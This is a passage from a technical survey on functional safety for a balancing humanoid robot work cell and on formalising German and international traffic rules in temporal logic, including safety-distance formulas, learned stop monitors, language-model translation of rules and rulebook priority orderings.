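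The engineers built a work cell for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, and made the robot stop by standing still under power. They tentatively compare this to Category 1 but leave the classification open. By the definitions above, it looks more like Category 2, at least until someone switches the robot off. If it is Category 2, the standards would not accept it as an emergency stop. A robot that sat or lay down before losing power would fit Category 1 better, but it would need more time and floor space.

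### Counting dangerous failures

In functional safety, only some failures of a protective function count as dangerous. If a contactor, the heavy switch that feeds current to a machine's motors, sticks open, the machine stays idle. The failure is dangerous if the contacts weld together, because the machine then keeps running after someone presses the emergency stop button.

ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour, or PFHD. The grades, called performance levels, run from a to e. Level e requires a PFHD below 10⁻⁷, or less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), where SIL 3 has the same PFHD limit as level e and SIL 2 allows ten times as many failures.

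Nobody can watch one machine for ten million hours, so engineers calculate the rate from data on its parts. For a contactor, they start with the number of switching cycles after which a tenth of a test batch has failed, then take into account how often the machine switches and what share of the failures is dangerous. Putting a second contactor in series lowers the rate, because either one can cut the power. Higher diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects, also lowers the rate. If the safety controller checks after every stop that both contactors have opened, it can detect that one has welded shut and block a restart before the other fails too. Engineers also have to allow for common causes of failure, such as a power surge that welds both contactors.

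The Siemens engineers cite a worked example from their company's support pages, an emergency stop for an ordinary machine:

| Part of the chain | PFHD, ISO 13849-1 | PFHD, IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (stop button) | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.12 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation (safety controller) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

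The ISO total amounts to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation, or one every year and a half among 10,000 such machines. The two methods differ by a factor of five on the same pair of contactors, so the figures are rough estimates, but both totals are well within the limit for the highest rating.

### Why a certifier needs more than a proof

Suppose someone proved that the balancing software could bring a humanoid to a stable stand from every state it can reach while walking. The proof would assume that the computer runs, the sensors give correct readings and the motors carry out commands. If the computer crashed once in 10,000 hours, the robot would lose its balance about that often, a thousand times the rate SIL 3 allows. A certifier needs failure rates to know how often the proof's assumptions will be false.

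The proof would still be useful, because redundancy offers little protection against a design error. Two computers that run the same flawed program will make the same mistake. A low failure rate also does not show that the function does the right thing. For example, the two contactors in the table would reliably cut power to a walking humanoid, which would then fall.

### The Siemens cell

The G1 walks between two stations along a conveyor in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and the open side has a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it. If something interrupts the beams or someone presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller outside the robot sends a stop message over a wireless link. The link uses PROFIsafe, a protocol with numbered messages, checksums and a timeout.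 The robot may move again only after an operator acknowledges the stop.

The engineers could use certified parts and established methods for every step before the message leaves the controller. They have not yet recalculated the failure rates for their own devices, so the figures from the support pages only indicate what such a chain can achieve.

On the robot, an industrial control program receives the message and commands the balancing software to halt. These two programs take the place of the contactors. The control program runs on the G1's ordinary onboard computer, which has no safety rating. The balancing software is proprietary, and nobody has established how often it fails dangerously or what share of its faults it would detect. The failure rates along the chain add up, so one unknown rate leaves the total unknown, and the engineers therefore claim no rating for the complete system.

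The tests show that the stop can work. They interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, for instance by switching off the wireless access point. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. But twelve successes in twelve trials are compatible with a failure probability of up to 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating SIL 2 by testing alone would require about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure.

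A humanoid also can't make itself safer simply by braking harder, because an abrupt halt can tip it too far to recover its balance. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but in mid-step it generally has to put its foot down first, so the stopping time depends on when in the stride the stop message arrives.

### What an uncertain stopping time does to the distance

The light curtain has to be far enough from the robot that a person who walks through it cannot reach the robot before it has stopped. The engineers take the formula for this from ISO 13855:

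S = K·T + C

S is the minimum distance, and K is the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. T here is the whole time from detection to standstill, including braking. For a light curtain that detects objects of d millimetres, the margin C for undetected reaching is 8(d − 14) millimetres.

The components of T are:

| Component | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms |
| Input module | 4–10 ms |
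| Safety controller | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless link | 30–39 ms, with a timeout at 192 ms |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The study puts the worst-case T at about 1.1 seconds, which includes the usual wireless delay of 39 milliseconds rather than the 192 milliseconds that may pass before the timeout. Using the longer delay gives a T of 1.27 seconds, which agrees better with the slowest of the communication tests.

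The engineers do not publish a value for S. If the curtain detects objects of 30 millimetres, C is 128 millimetres and the formula gives these distances:

| Case | T | S |
|---|---|---|
| All components at their shortest | 0.37 s | 0.71 m |
| All at their longest, usual wireless delay | 1.12 s | 1.92 m |
| All at their longest, wireless timeout | 1.27 s | 2.16 m |
| As above, but the robot needs 2 s to stop | 2.27 s | 3.76 m |

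Every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 centimetres to the required distance. In the study's worst case, that distance is longer than the shorter side of the workspace. The last row is hypothetical, but the measurements don't rule it out. The study reports that the robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, but it doesn't give the number of trials, and a stop could take longer than any observed in the tests.

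The formula also assumes the robot is standing still, but it may be walking towards the curtain. At half a metre per second, it would come 39 centimetres closer during the timeout and one second of even braking. The engineers handle this by restricting the robot's route and speed. ISO replaced the 2010 edition of the standard in November 2024. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, says in its guide *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* that the calculation must now include any movement of the danger point after a person triggers the safeguard. The guide's formula is S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where DDS is the new name for C and Z stands for supplements.

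Even the new edition probably does not cover a robot that topples through the curtain, because its stated scope excludes protection against risks from "gravity falls" (ISO, 2024).

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a robot can stop safely only from some states, it could try to stay in them. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to identify those states. They define V(x) as the probability that a fixed stopping routine, started in state x, brings the robot to a stable standing pose within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint. The monitor estimates V(x) while the robot works and triggers the stop when the estimate falls below a threshold α.

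To get training data, the team recorded a G1 carrying objects from a conveyor, restarted a simulation from moments in those recordings, and ran the stopping routine to see what happened. They then sampled more densely where the monitor made mistakes. In a purely simulated version of the task, a monitor trained this way caught 87.9 percent of the states from which the robot could not stop safely, using about 7,300 training samples. With uniform sampling, it took about 12,600 samples to reach 89.2 percent.

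When the team sampled the simulated task evenly over time, the stop failed from about 28 percent of the states. Most failures were collisions rather than falls. The routine moves the arms to a fixed pose without regard to the surroundings, so the upper body hit something if the robot was picking up or putting down an object. An engineer could use this finding to improve the stopping routine even without running the monitor on the robot.

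Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can meet SIL 2 because, at a strict setting, it caught 99.38 percent of the simulated states from which the robot could not stop safely. At that setting, it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the states from which the robot could have stopped safely. On recordings from five new runs of the real robot, it caught 94.1 percent of unstoppable states, with false alarms in 30 percent of safe ones. In simulations with a grippier floor, the share it caught fell from 88.8 to 74.7 percent because the robot tripped in ways missing from the training data.

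According to its definition, raising the threshold α should make the monitor stricter, but in the published results, lowering α makes it stricter. An engineer who followed the formula would therefore adjust α in the wrong direction.

The argument for SIL 2 also mixes success per use with failures per hour. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, requires at least 99 percent success per use for SIL 2, but only for functions needed no more than once a year. For functions used more often, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours. A monitor that misses 0.62 percent of unstoppable states would meet that limit only if states in which a miss would cause harm occurred less than once in about 6,200 hours. In the test task, unstoppable states occurred every time the robot handled an object, although a miss causes harm only if the robot has to stop at that moment. The accuracy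 figure also covers only a running monitor, so it excludes crashed computers and broken sensor cables.

Three of the four Siemens engineers also co-wrote the monitor paper, which appeared in March. By August they were more cautious. They held that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but, because it is learned from data, does not by itself provide the failure rate and diagnostic coverage that certification requires.

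### A standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard covers the industrial use of robots that can fall over. According to the proposal for a new one, on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial settings.

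ISO approved the project, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, told ZDNet Korea (2026) in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and aimed to publish around May 2028. The project reached the committee draft stage in May 2026, according to ISO's June bulletin (2026), and the committee has begun consultation on that draft. The next version, a draft international standard, will need approval from at least 75 percent of the national bodies that vote. *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows that a European edition is also planned. That edition could later give manufacturers a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

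The draft applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". With this wording, the draft can cover four-legged and wheeled balancing robots as well as humanoids, without defining a humanoid. The committee will have to decide whether an emergency stop may leave the motors on and, if so, what evidence a manufacturer must give that the robot will stay standing. Part 1 covers only the robots themselves, in workplaces closed to the public. Integrators, who must work out how far from a humanoid to put the light curtain, will have to wait for Part 2 for guidance.

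## Motorway driving rules in temporal logic

A car following another on a motorway, like a robot arm near a worker, needs enough room to stop. ISO 10218 contains a formula for the robot's distance, but traffic law usually describes the car's only in general terms. Article 4(1) of the StVO, the German road traffic regulation, requires drivers, "as a rule", to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, so that they can stop safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops. Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 United Nations treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, contains a similar duty, also without giving a distance in metres.

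In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this duty and eight other German motorway rules into formulas in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They argue that traffic rules are imprecise because courts have to decide cases on little evidence. A self-driving car records the traffic around it, so it can check itself against exact rules.

### From the article to a formula

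For each rule, the team collected the statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, and restated the rule in precise, ordinary sentences that lawyers could check. Next, they defined predicates and combined them into a formula.

The restated rule requires a self-driving car to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one or several of them stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the self-driving car must restore the distance within a fixed time. The StVO sentence has no exception for cutting in, only the qualifier "as a rule".

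The formula needs four predicates about the self-driving car and one other vehicle:

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| *same_lane* | the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common |
| *in_front* | the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper |
| *cut_in* | the other vehicle straddles two or more lanes, including the car's, and points towards the car's lane |
| *safe_distance* | the gap is larger than a calculated minimum |

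With these, the rule becomes

always ( *same_lane* and *in_front* and not once[0, 3 s] ( *cut_in* and previously not *cut_in* ) → *safe_distance* ).

This is a formula of metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time intervals to operators such as "always" and "eventually". "Previously not *cut_in*" means that the predicate was false one time step ago, so the inner bracket is true only when a cut-in begins. "Once[0, 3 s]" is true if a cut-in began in the last three seconds. The formula therefore requires a safe distance from each vehicle ahead in the lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in no more than three seconds ago.

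The exception covers a case that the factory sign did not, where somebody else's movement puts the robot outside its safe set. But the formula only sets a deadline and doesn't limit the distance during the three seconds, so the car could speed up towards the vehicle that cut in. A driver who keeps drifting over the lane marking and back would also restart the three seconds each time.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates the same article without the exception, requiring a car to be at a safe distance from the vehicle in front at all times. A car therefore breaks the rule as soon as another vehicle cuts in too closely, even though the other vehicle caused the violation. Neither version fully captures the phrase "as a rule", which lets a court excuse cases that nobody has listed.

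### How many metres are sufficient?

The predicate *safe_distance* still needs a number. Let the car drive at speed v, with reaction time t and braking a, and let the vehicle ahead drive at speed v_l and brake as hard as it can, at a_l. The car's stopping distance has the same two terms as the robot arm's, but the leader also travels v_l²/(2a_l) before it stops, so the gap must be at least the difference:

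d = vt + v²/(2a) − v_l²/(2a_l).

Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour. If they can brake equally hard, the two braking terms cancel and only the reaction distance remains. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, that is 15 metres. Maierhofer and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking rates of 10 metres per second squared for the following car and 10.5 for the leader. The minimum gap is 9 + 45 − 42.9, or about 11 metres.

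Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is more cautious. It assumes that the car may still be accelerating, at up to a_max, during its reaction time. After that it brakes at no less than b_min, while the leader brakes at no more than b_max:

d = vt + ½a_max·t² + (v + a_max·t)²/(2b_min) − v_l²/(2b_max).

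With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking at 4 for the car and 8 for the vehicle ahead, the required distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres. If the car could also count on braking at 8, it would need only 19 metres. The other 60 metres come from the assumption that the car brakes half as hard as the vehicle ahead.

UN Regulation No. 157, which sets approval requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without a driver's input, expresses the following distance as a time. The required gap grows with speed and reaches 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 kilometres per hour. For higher speeds, the amended regulation uses the minimum distance required in the country where the car is driving, so in Germany Article 4(1) applies again. The table extends the 1.6 seconds to 30 metres per second only for comparison.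 It also includes the two-second gap that the UK Highway Code recommends to drivers.

| Basis | Distance at 30 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Values of Maierhofer and colleagues | 11 m | 0.4 s |
| Equal braking, 0.5 s reaction | 15 m | 0.5 s |
| UN Regulation 157, extended from 60 km/h | 48 m | 1.6 s |
| Two-second gap | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| RSS with the values above | 79 m | 2.6 s |

Every row is a reasonable attempt to make "sufficient" exact, yet the longest distance is about seven times the shortest. The shortest requires nearly perfect brakes and tyres. If worn tyres limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared while the car in front could brake at 10.5, the following car would need 30 metres, but a monitor set to 11 metres would still report that it was obeying the law.

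The choice of distance also affects the exception. Suppose a vehicle cuts in 8 metres ahead at the same speed of 30 metres per second. Under the 11-metre rule, the car only has to slow to 29 metres per second, because at that speed it needs 7.9 metres. With the RSS values, it would have to slow to about 22 metres per second within the three seconds, braking steadily at 2.7 metres per second squared. Maierhofer and colleagues count anything beyond 2 as abrupt, although their rule against unnecessary braking exempts a car whose gap is too short. Regulation 157 has a similar exception but no fixed deadline. The system must restore the gap at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency.

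### Time limits and degrees of compliance

Esterle and colleagues wrote their rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express the order of events but not how long they last. This is enough for a rule about passing, where the car is first behind another vehicle, then beside it, then in front. The stop-sign rule in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) includes a duration, so it is written in metric temporal logic (MTL). It requires a car that passes the stop line at a stop sign to have earlier stood still for three seconds within a metre of a stop line. The sign requires drivers to stop and give way, and the team chose the three seconds as a parameter.

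The formula doesn't limit how long ago the earlier stop happened or require it to have been at the same stop line. A monitor that ran for a whole journey would therefore accept one proper stop at the first sign as compliance at all the later ones. The paper avoids this by assuming that each recording contains a single intersection, so anyone who uses the formula in a real car has to reset the monitor between intersections.

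MTL formulas are either true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on measured quantities and can also give each formula a number, called its robustness. The robustness is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size shows by how much. For "the gap is at least 60 metres", the robustness is the gap in metres minus 60. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

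Suppose a car measures gaps of 68, 63, 57 and 61 metres, one second apart. The margins above 60 metres are 8, 3, −3 and 1, so the rule "always at least 60 metres" has a robustness of −3, the smallest margin. A more tolerant rule might be "always, eventually within one second, at least 60 metres". For each reading, the monitor takes the larger of that margin and the next, which gives 8, 3, 1 and 1. The smallest of these is 1, so the car satisfies the tolerant rule by one metre.

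In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) consider such margins useful for words like "sufficient". A planner can also use them to determine which of two bad options is worse. However, the result depends on the units. If the car is 3 metres too close and drives 2 metres per second too fast, the robustness of "keep your distance and keep to the speed limit" is −3, the larger of the two violations. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead, the speeding counts as −7.2 and the robustness becomes −7.2. An engineer has to decide how many metres of missing distance are as bad as one kilometre per hour of speeding, and no traffic code specifies this. The robustness of an "always" rule also depends only on the worst moment, so driving 3 metres too close for an instant scores the same as doing it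 for an hour.

### Where the other numbers come from

Esterle and colleagues divide each rule into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must do. They then look for exceptions and add the negation of each one to the premise. For example, the premise of the ban on passing on the right excludes acceleration lanes, lanes that branch off, dense traffic, and roads in built-up areas that aren't motorways.

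Courts had already settled some of the vague terms. The StVO does not define overtaking, and in 2017 researchers had formalised it as changing lane, passing and returning. Esterle and colleagues changed the formula because passing alone counts as overtaking under a 1968 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The law also allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. A court had set the difference at 10 kilometres per hour for trucks, and the team applied the same figure to cars because they found no other. They had no legal value for "dense" traffic, so they set the threshold at eight or more other vehicles within 20 metres.

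The 2020 interstate rules contain similar choices. Drivers must not travel so slowly that they impede traffic, and Maierhofer and colleagues set the limit at 15 metres per second below the permitted or suggested speed. On a motorway with a suggested speed of 132 kilometres per hour, a car may therefore drive at 80 even with no vehicle ahead. Cars in the right lane may pass a slow queue on the left at a "slightly higher" speed, which the researchers interpret as less than 20 kilometres per hour faster.

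The 2017 definition of overtaking comes from *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues. They first wrote the rules with abstract propositions such as "maintaining safe distance" and then defined each proposition in terms of position, speed and acceleration. They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the second step and to generate the monitor's code. Such a proof rules out a wrong sign in the distance formula or a programming error in the check, but not a wrong value for how hard a vehicle can brake.

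Some formalisations of traffic rules leave numerical limits unspecified. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) formalised two British rules on entering a road junction, both of which require a "safe gap". Their logic defines this as a free stretch of road of at least a minimum length, which they leave unspecified because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. This is faithful to the Highway Code, but a car cannot use the rules until someone supplies the minimum length.

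### How often people break the formalised rules

Researchers have checked recordings of ordinary traffic against their formulas, both to learn how people drive and to find mistakes in the formulas. Esterle and colleagues found errors in their predicates this way, and they note that a violation rate near 100 percent would probably mean the formula was wrong. A rate of 30 percent is harder to interpret, since it may come from careless drivers or a badly chosen threshold.

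Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, each recorded for several seconds:

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| Speed limit | 77.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| No passing on the right | 99.17% |
| No impeding of traffic | 99.79% |
| All evaluated rules | 36.56% |

If the violations had been independent, about 46 percent of the vehicles would have kept every rule. The actual share was 37 percent, so different drivers tended to break different rules. One likely reason is that a driver stuck close behind another car has little chance to speed.

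The distance rule requires only 11 metres when both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, but the required distance grows quickly when the vehicle behind is faster. A car doing 35 metres per second behind a truck doing 22 needs about 48 metres, and it counts as being in the truck's lane until it has completely left it. A driver who pulls out to overtake a little late therefore breaks the rule, and the monitor counts a vehicle as a violator after a single such moment. This helps explain why more than a third of the vehicles failed the rule.

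Esterle and colleagues measured violations as a share of time instead of a share of vehicles. Drivers followed too closely about 8 percent of the time at a German merging point and about 4 percent at a Chinese one. In both countries, roughly one in four lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. The team reports many more distance violations than an earlier study of the same kind because its formula included the driver's reaction time and the earlier one did not. The Chinese drivers broke the rule on speed differences when overtaking much more often than the German drivers, but the formula for that rule came from the German traffic code and a German court.

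At two German intersections, about 90 percent of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule. This figure overstates compliance among drivers who passed a stop sign, because the formula is an "if … then" statement that is also true of every vehicle that never passes one. Maierhofer and colleagues point out that most of the recorded vehicles didn't. If a quarter of them had, for instance, about 40 percent of those drivers would have broken the rule. Most of the offenders rolled slowly over the line, and some stopped on it or just behind it. In the same paper, 18 percent of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, but those vehicles were simulated and behaved at random.

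These results make it difficult to demand strict compliance from self-driving cars without checking what the formula measures. If a car always kept 79 metres from the vehicle ahead, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to fall back each time. With the 11-metre rule, a car with fast reactions could probably obey the law and still keep up with traffic, as Maierhofer and colleagues expect automated vehicles in general to do.

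### Monitoring a drive and planning one

A monitor computes the predicates at each time step and updates its verdict on the formula. Esterle and colleagues use a program to convert each LTL formula into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. For the ban on passing on the right, the automaton's state records whether the car has been behind the other vehicle and then to its right. If the car then moves in front, the automaton enters a state that marks the rule as violated.

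Monitoring a recording is easier than monitoring a car on the road, because some rules refer to the future. One of the interstate rules forbids moving into the rightmost lane if a vehicle ahead on the access ramp is about to join the motorway. In the formula, "about to join" means that the vehicle eventually does so. The monitor can check this in a recording, but on the road it has to rely on a prediction, which will sometimes be wrong. The distance rule does not have this problem, since everything inside its "always" concerns the present or the past.

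Monitoring alone detects a violation only after it has happened, so planning software has to use the rules before the car acts. The simplest way is to plan several paths and discard those that fail the monitor. Rules that amount to an inequality can go directly into the planning calculation. The distance rule, for example, gives h = gap − d, and the car must keep h ≥ 0, just like the cart in front of the marked zone. If the car may sometimes break a rule, planners can instead penalise violations, according to the survey by Manas and colleagues. Other planners apply the law to whole manoeuvres. A system by Han and colleagues, for instance, looks up the rules that apply to the scene and removes lane changes from the options in a no-passing zone.

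Recent papers extend this work. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) covers how to choose a path when the car has to break some rule, by minimising violations of the highest-ranked rules first. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) combines statements about time and space in a form that can be used by a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours for violations. *SanDRA* (2025) lets a language model make the driving decisions and uses reachability analysis, the method behind SARA shield, to keep them safe.

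### Language models as translators

Translating each country's whole traffic code by hand would take experts in law and logic a long time. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) tested whether language models could write the first draft. They compiled 50 traffic rules, mostly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention, each paired with an MTL formula. Each model received an instruction, a list of allowed operators and two worked examples, then translated the other rules. In one version of the test, the examples also showed the reasoning step by step.

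| Model | With reasoning steps | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.91% | 43.75% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.66% | 39.58% |
| StarCoder | 50.00% | 12.50% |
| Falcon-7b | 37.50% | 12.50% |
| Bloomz | 22.91% | 10.41% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 48 rules, of which GPT-4 translated 35 correctly and GPT-3.5-turbo translated 32. The method also translated three of six rules for ships correctly. Both GPT models date from 2023, so these scores are not a reliable estimate of what current models can do.

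GPT-4's formulas were all grammatical MTL. Most of its mistakes were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong predicates. For example, a rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs an "or", because no car is at both at once. Only the GPT models got this right. A program that checks grammar will accept a formula with the wrong connective, so a person who understands both the rule and the logic has to read every draft. The team intends the system to be used with such a reviewer.

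Human experts make the same mistake. The 2020 interstate paper defines "unnecessary braking" with an "if … then" where it needs an "and". Under the printed definition, a car that isn't braking counts as braking unnecessarily, so it breaks the rule whenever it cruises or accelerates. The table reports 95 percent compliance, so the team's software must have used a different definition. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, give an LTL formula for the British stop-sign rule in which the scope of "always" is too wide. The formula requires at every moment that the car will still enter the junction, so a car that crosses it once and never returns has broken the rule.

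The TR2MTL scores also measure agreement with the reference formulas, which can be legally incorrect. One published example requires a car at a roundabout or crossroads to yield to pedestrians and cyclists unless it is at traffic sign 205, which means "give way" in Germany. A model that reproduced this formula would be marked correct, even though the formula exempts drivers from yielding where a sign requires it.

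Before the test, Manas and colleagues had also replaced vague phrases with concrete ones. The StVO requires drivers to go slowly enough to keep constant control of the vehicle, but the dataset only requires a speed below the maximum limit. A driver on an icy road can stay below that limit and still slide off. Esterle and colleagues interpret the same article as a limit on the forces that the tyres can transmit, which is closer to its purpose. The test therefore left out the hardest part of the translation, which is deciding what a word like "control" or "sufficient" should mean.

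A newer use of language models makes errors less dangerous. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model drafts the STL formulas, which are then used to generate risky traffic situations for testing. A wrong formula immediately results in a badly chosen test, whereas the same mistake in a car's planner could put the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

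## Exceptions, conflicts and vague terms in traffic law

Even a simple traffic rule can depend on context. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, gives the example of a self-driving car stopped behind a parked lorry on a two-way road, with no room to pass without crossing the solid centre line. A solid line generally rules out overtaking, but crossing it may be lawful if a stationary vehicle blocks the way and the driver can pass safely. Most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic, cross the line and drive on. If the car's software treats every traffic rule as a constraint that must hold, the car will wait until the lorry leaves, possibly overnight.

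Suppose a lane is 3.5 metres wide, with a solid line on the side away from the kerb. A lorry takes up the 2.5 metres next to the kerb, and a car 1.8 metres wide has to keep half a metre clear of it. Let y be the distance from the kerb to the far side of the car. Passing the lorry requires y ≥ 4.8, and the solid line requires y ≤ 3.5. No value of y meets both conditions, so a planner that has to keep clear of the lorry, stay inside the line and eventually get past will report that the problem is infeasible, without identifying which rule to relax. If the engineer drops the requirement to get past, the problem becomes feasible and the solution is for the car to wait.

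Waiting is not always possible. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb too close for the car to stop, braking may mean hitting the pedestrian and swerving may mean hitting an oncoming car. Ashton compares this to deadlock, which in model checking is a state with no permitted next step. A human driver in this position still breaks a law but may be able to plead necessity. Ashton suggests that software may need a "meta ordering" of laws for these cases.

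### Ranking rules instead of adding up penalties

Engineers often avoid infeasibility by giving each violation a penalty and letting the planner minimise the weighted sum. The planner then always finds an answer, but it can break any rule to better satisfy another. Suppose the penalty is 5 for the discomfort of braking hard and 1,000 for a collision. The car will accept an extra collision risk of up to one in 200 to avoid braking hard. Raising the collision penalty to 100,000 lowers that limit to one in 20,000, but the car still trades safety for comfort. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a computer scientist who has worked on autonomous vehicles in industry, makes this objection in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*. She adds that a single score makes it hard to see afterwards why the robot chose what it did.

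In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues replaced the weights with priorities and used the method on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, there is a higher-ranked rule that A violates less.

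For the car behind the lorry, take three possible trajectories and three rules, with invented numbers:

| Trajectory | Collision (impact speed) | Solid line (time across it) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the lorry leaves | 0 | 0 | 600 s |
| Pass at once and clip an oncoming car | 2 m/s | 5 s | 0 |
| Let the oncoming car go by, then pass | 0 | 5 s | 15 s |

With the rules ranked in the order of the columns, the car waits. Waiting and passing later are equal on collisions, but waiting avoids crossing the line, so delay doesn't affect the choice. The car stays stuck for as long as it did under strict constraints. If delay ranks above the line, the car lets the oncoming car go by and then passes, as most drivers would. But this ranking would also make it cross a solid line to save one second behind a bus that is picking up passengers.

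An engineer can fix this by counting only the delay beyond, say, 60 seconds. A 20-second bus stop then doesn't violate the delay rule, so the car obeys the line rule and waits. Behind the lorry, waiting violates the delay rule by 540 seconds and passing later doesn't violate it, so the car passes. The exception for parked lorries is now hidden in the definition of "delay", which depends on a threshold that someone had to choose.

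One advantage of ranking is that it never compares violations of one rule with violations of another, so the choice of units cannot change the result, as it can with the robustness values of signal temporal logic.

Ranking is less suited to expressing an absolute limit. Wongpiromsarn says that safety should be "a hard limit that the system never crosses", but she also criticises hard constraints because the robot must still act when it can't satisfy them. A rulebook lets the robot act in that case by crossing the limit as little as possible. A strict ranking also handles small risks badly. If the top rule measures the probability of a collision, reducing that probability by one in a billion outweighs any delay, so the car should never drive at all. In practice, the engineer has to set a level below which a risk counts as zero.

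### Who sets the ranking

The 2019 version already allowed a rulebook to have several authors, and Censi and colleagues worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing priorities. Konstantin Slutsky, a mathematician and co-author, explains in the Iowa State article how this could divide the work between legislators and companies. A law might put "avoid harming humans or property" at the top and leave open whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb. Each manufacturer could then rank those two goals as it liked, provided both stayed below avoiding harm.

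Existing law contains only parts of such a ranking. In Germany, for example, a police officer's signals override traffic lights, which override priority signs. The German traffic code does not contain a complete ranking, and Slutsky's division of labour would leave manufacturers to resolve many everyday conflicts.

Rulebooks can also leave rules unranked against each other. Suppose the law puts collisions first but leaves the solid line and the delay unranked. Passing at once is still ruled out, because passing later is better on collisions. But the rulebook doesn't rank waiting against passing later, since each is better on one of the unranked rules. Wongpiromsarn describes this as a strength because the method finds all the actions that are optimal under the priorities, and a regulator or court can check after a crash whether the robot took one of them. The robot can take only one action,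 however, so another part of the software has to choose, perhaps by picking the fastest option. A regulator who leaves two rules unranked in effect delegates the choice to whoever wrote that part, and either action will pass the later check.

Xiao and colleagues, as described in the survey by Manas and colleagues, require every rule to be comparable with every other, although several can share a rank. This removes gaps in the ordering, but engineers must then rank pairs of rules that no legislator has considered. The journal version of the rulebook method, *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli, 2026), still allows incomparable rules.

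### Rules that say "unless"

Legal drafters seldom deal with conflicts by ranking whole rules. They write exceptions, usually with "unless" or "except". A temporal-logic formula for the lorry would put the exception in the premise, as the motorway rules do: if there is a solid line and the lane is not blocked, do not cross. Defeasible logic keeps the general rule and the exception apart. Its rules hold normally, and a stronger rule can defeat them. For the lorry, three such rules would be:

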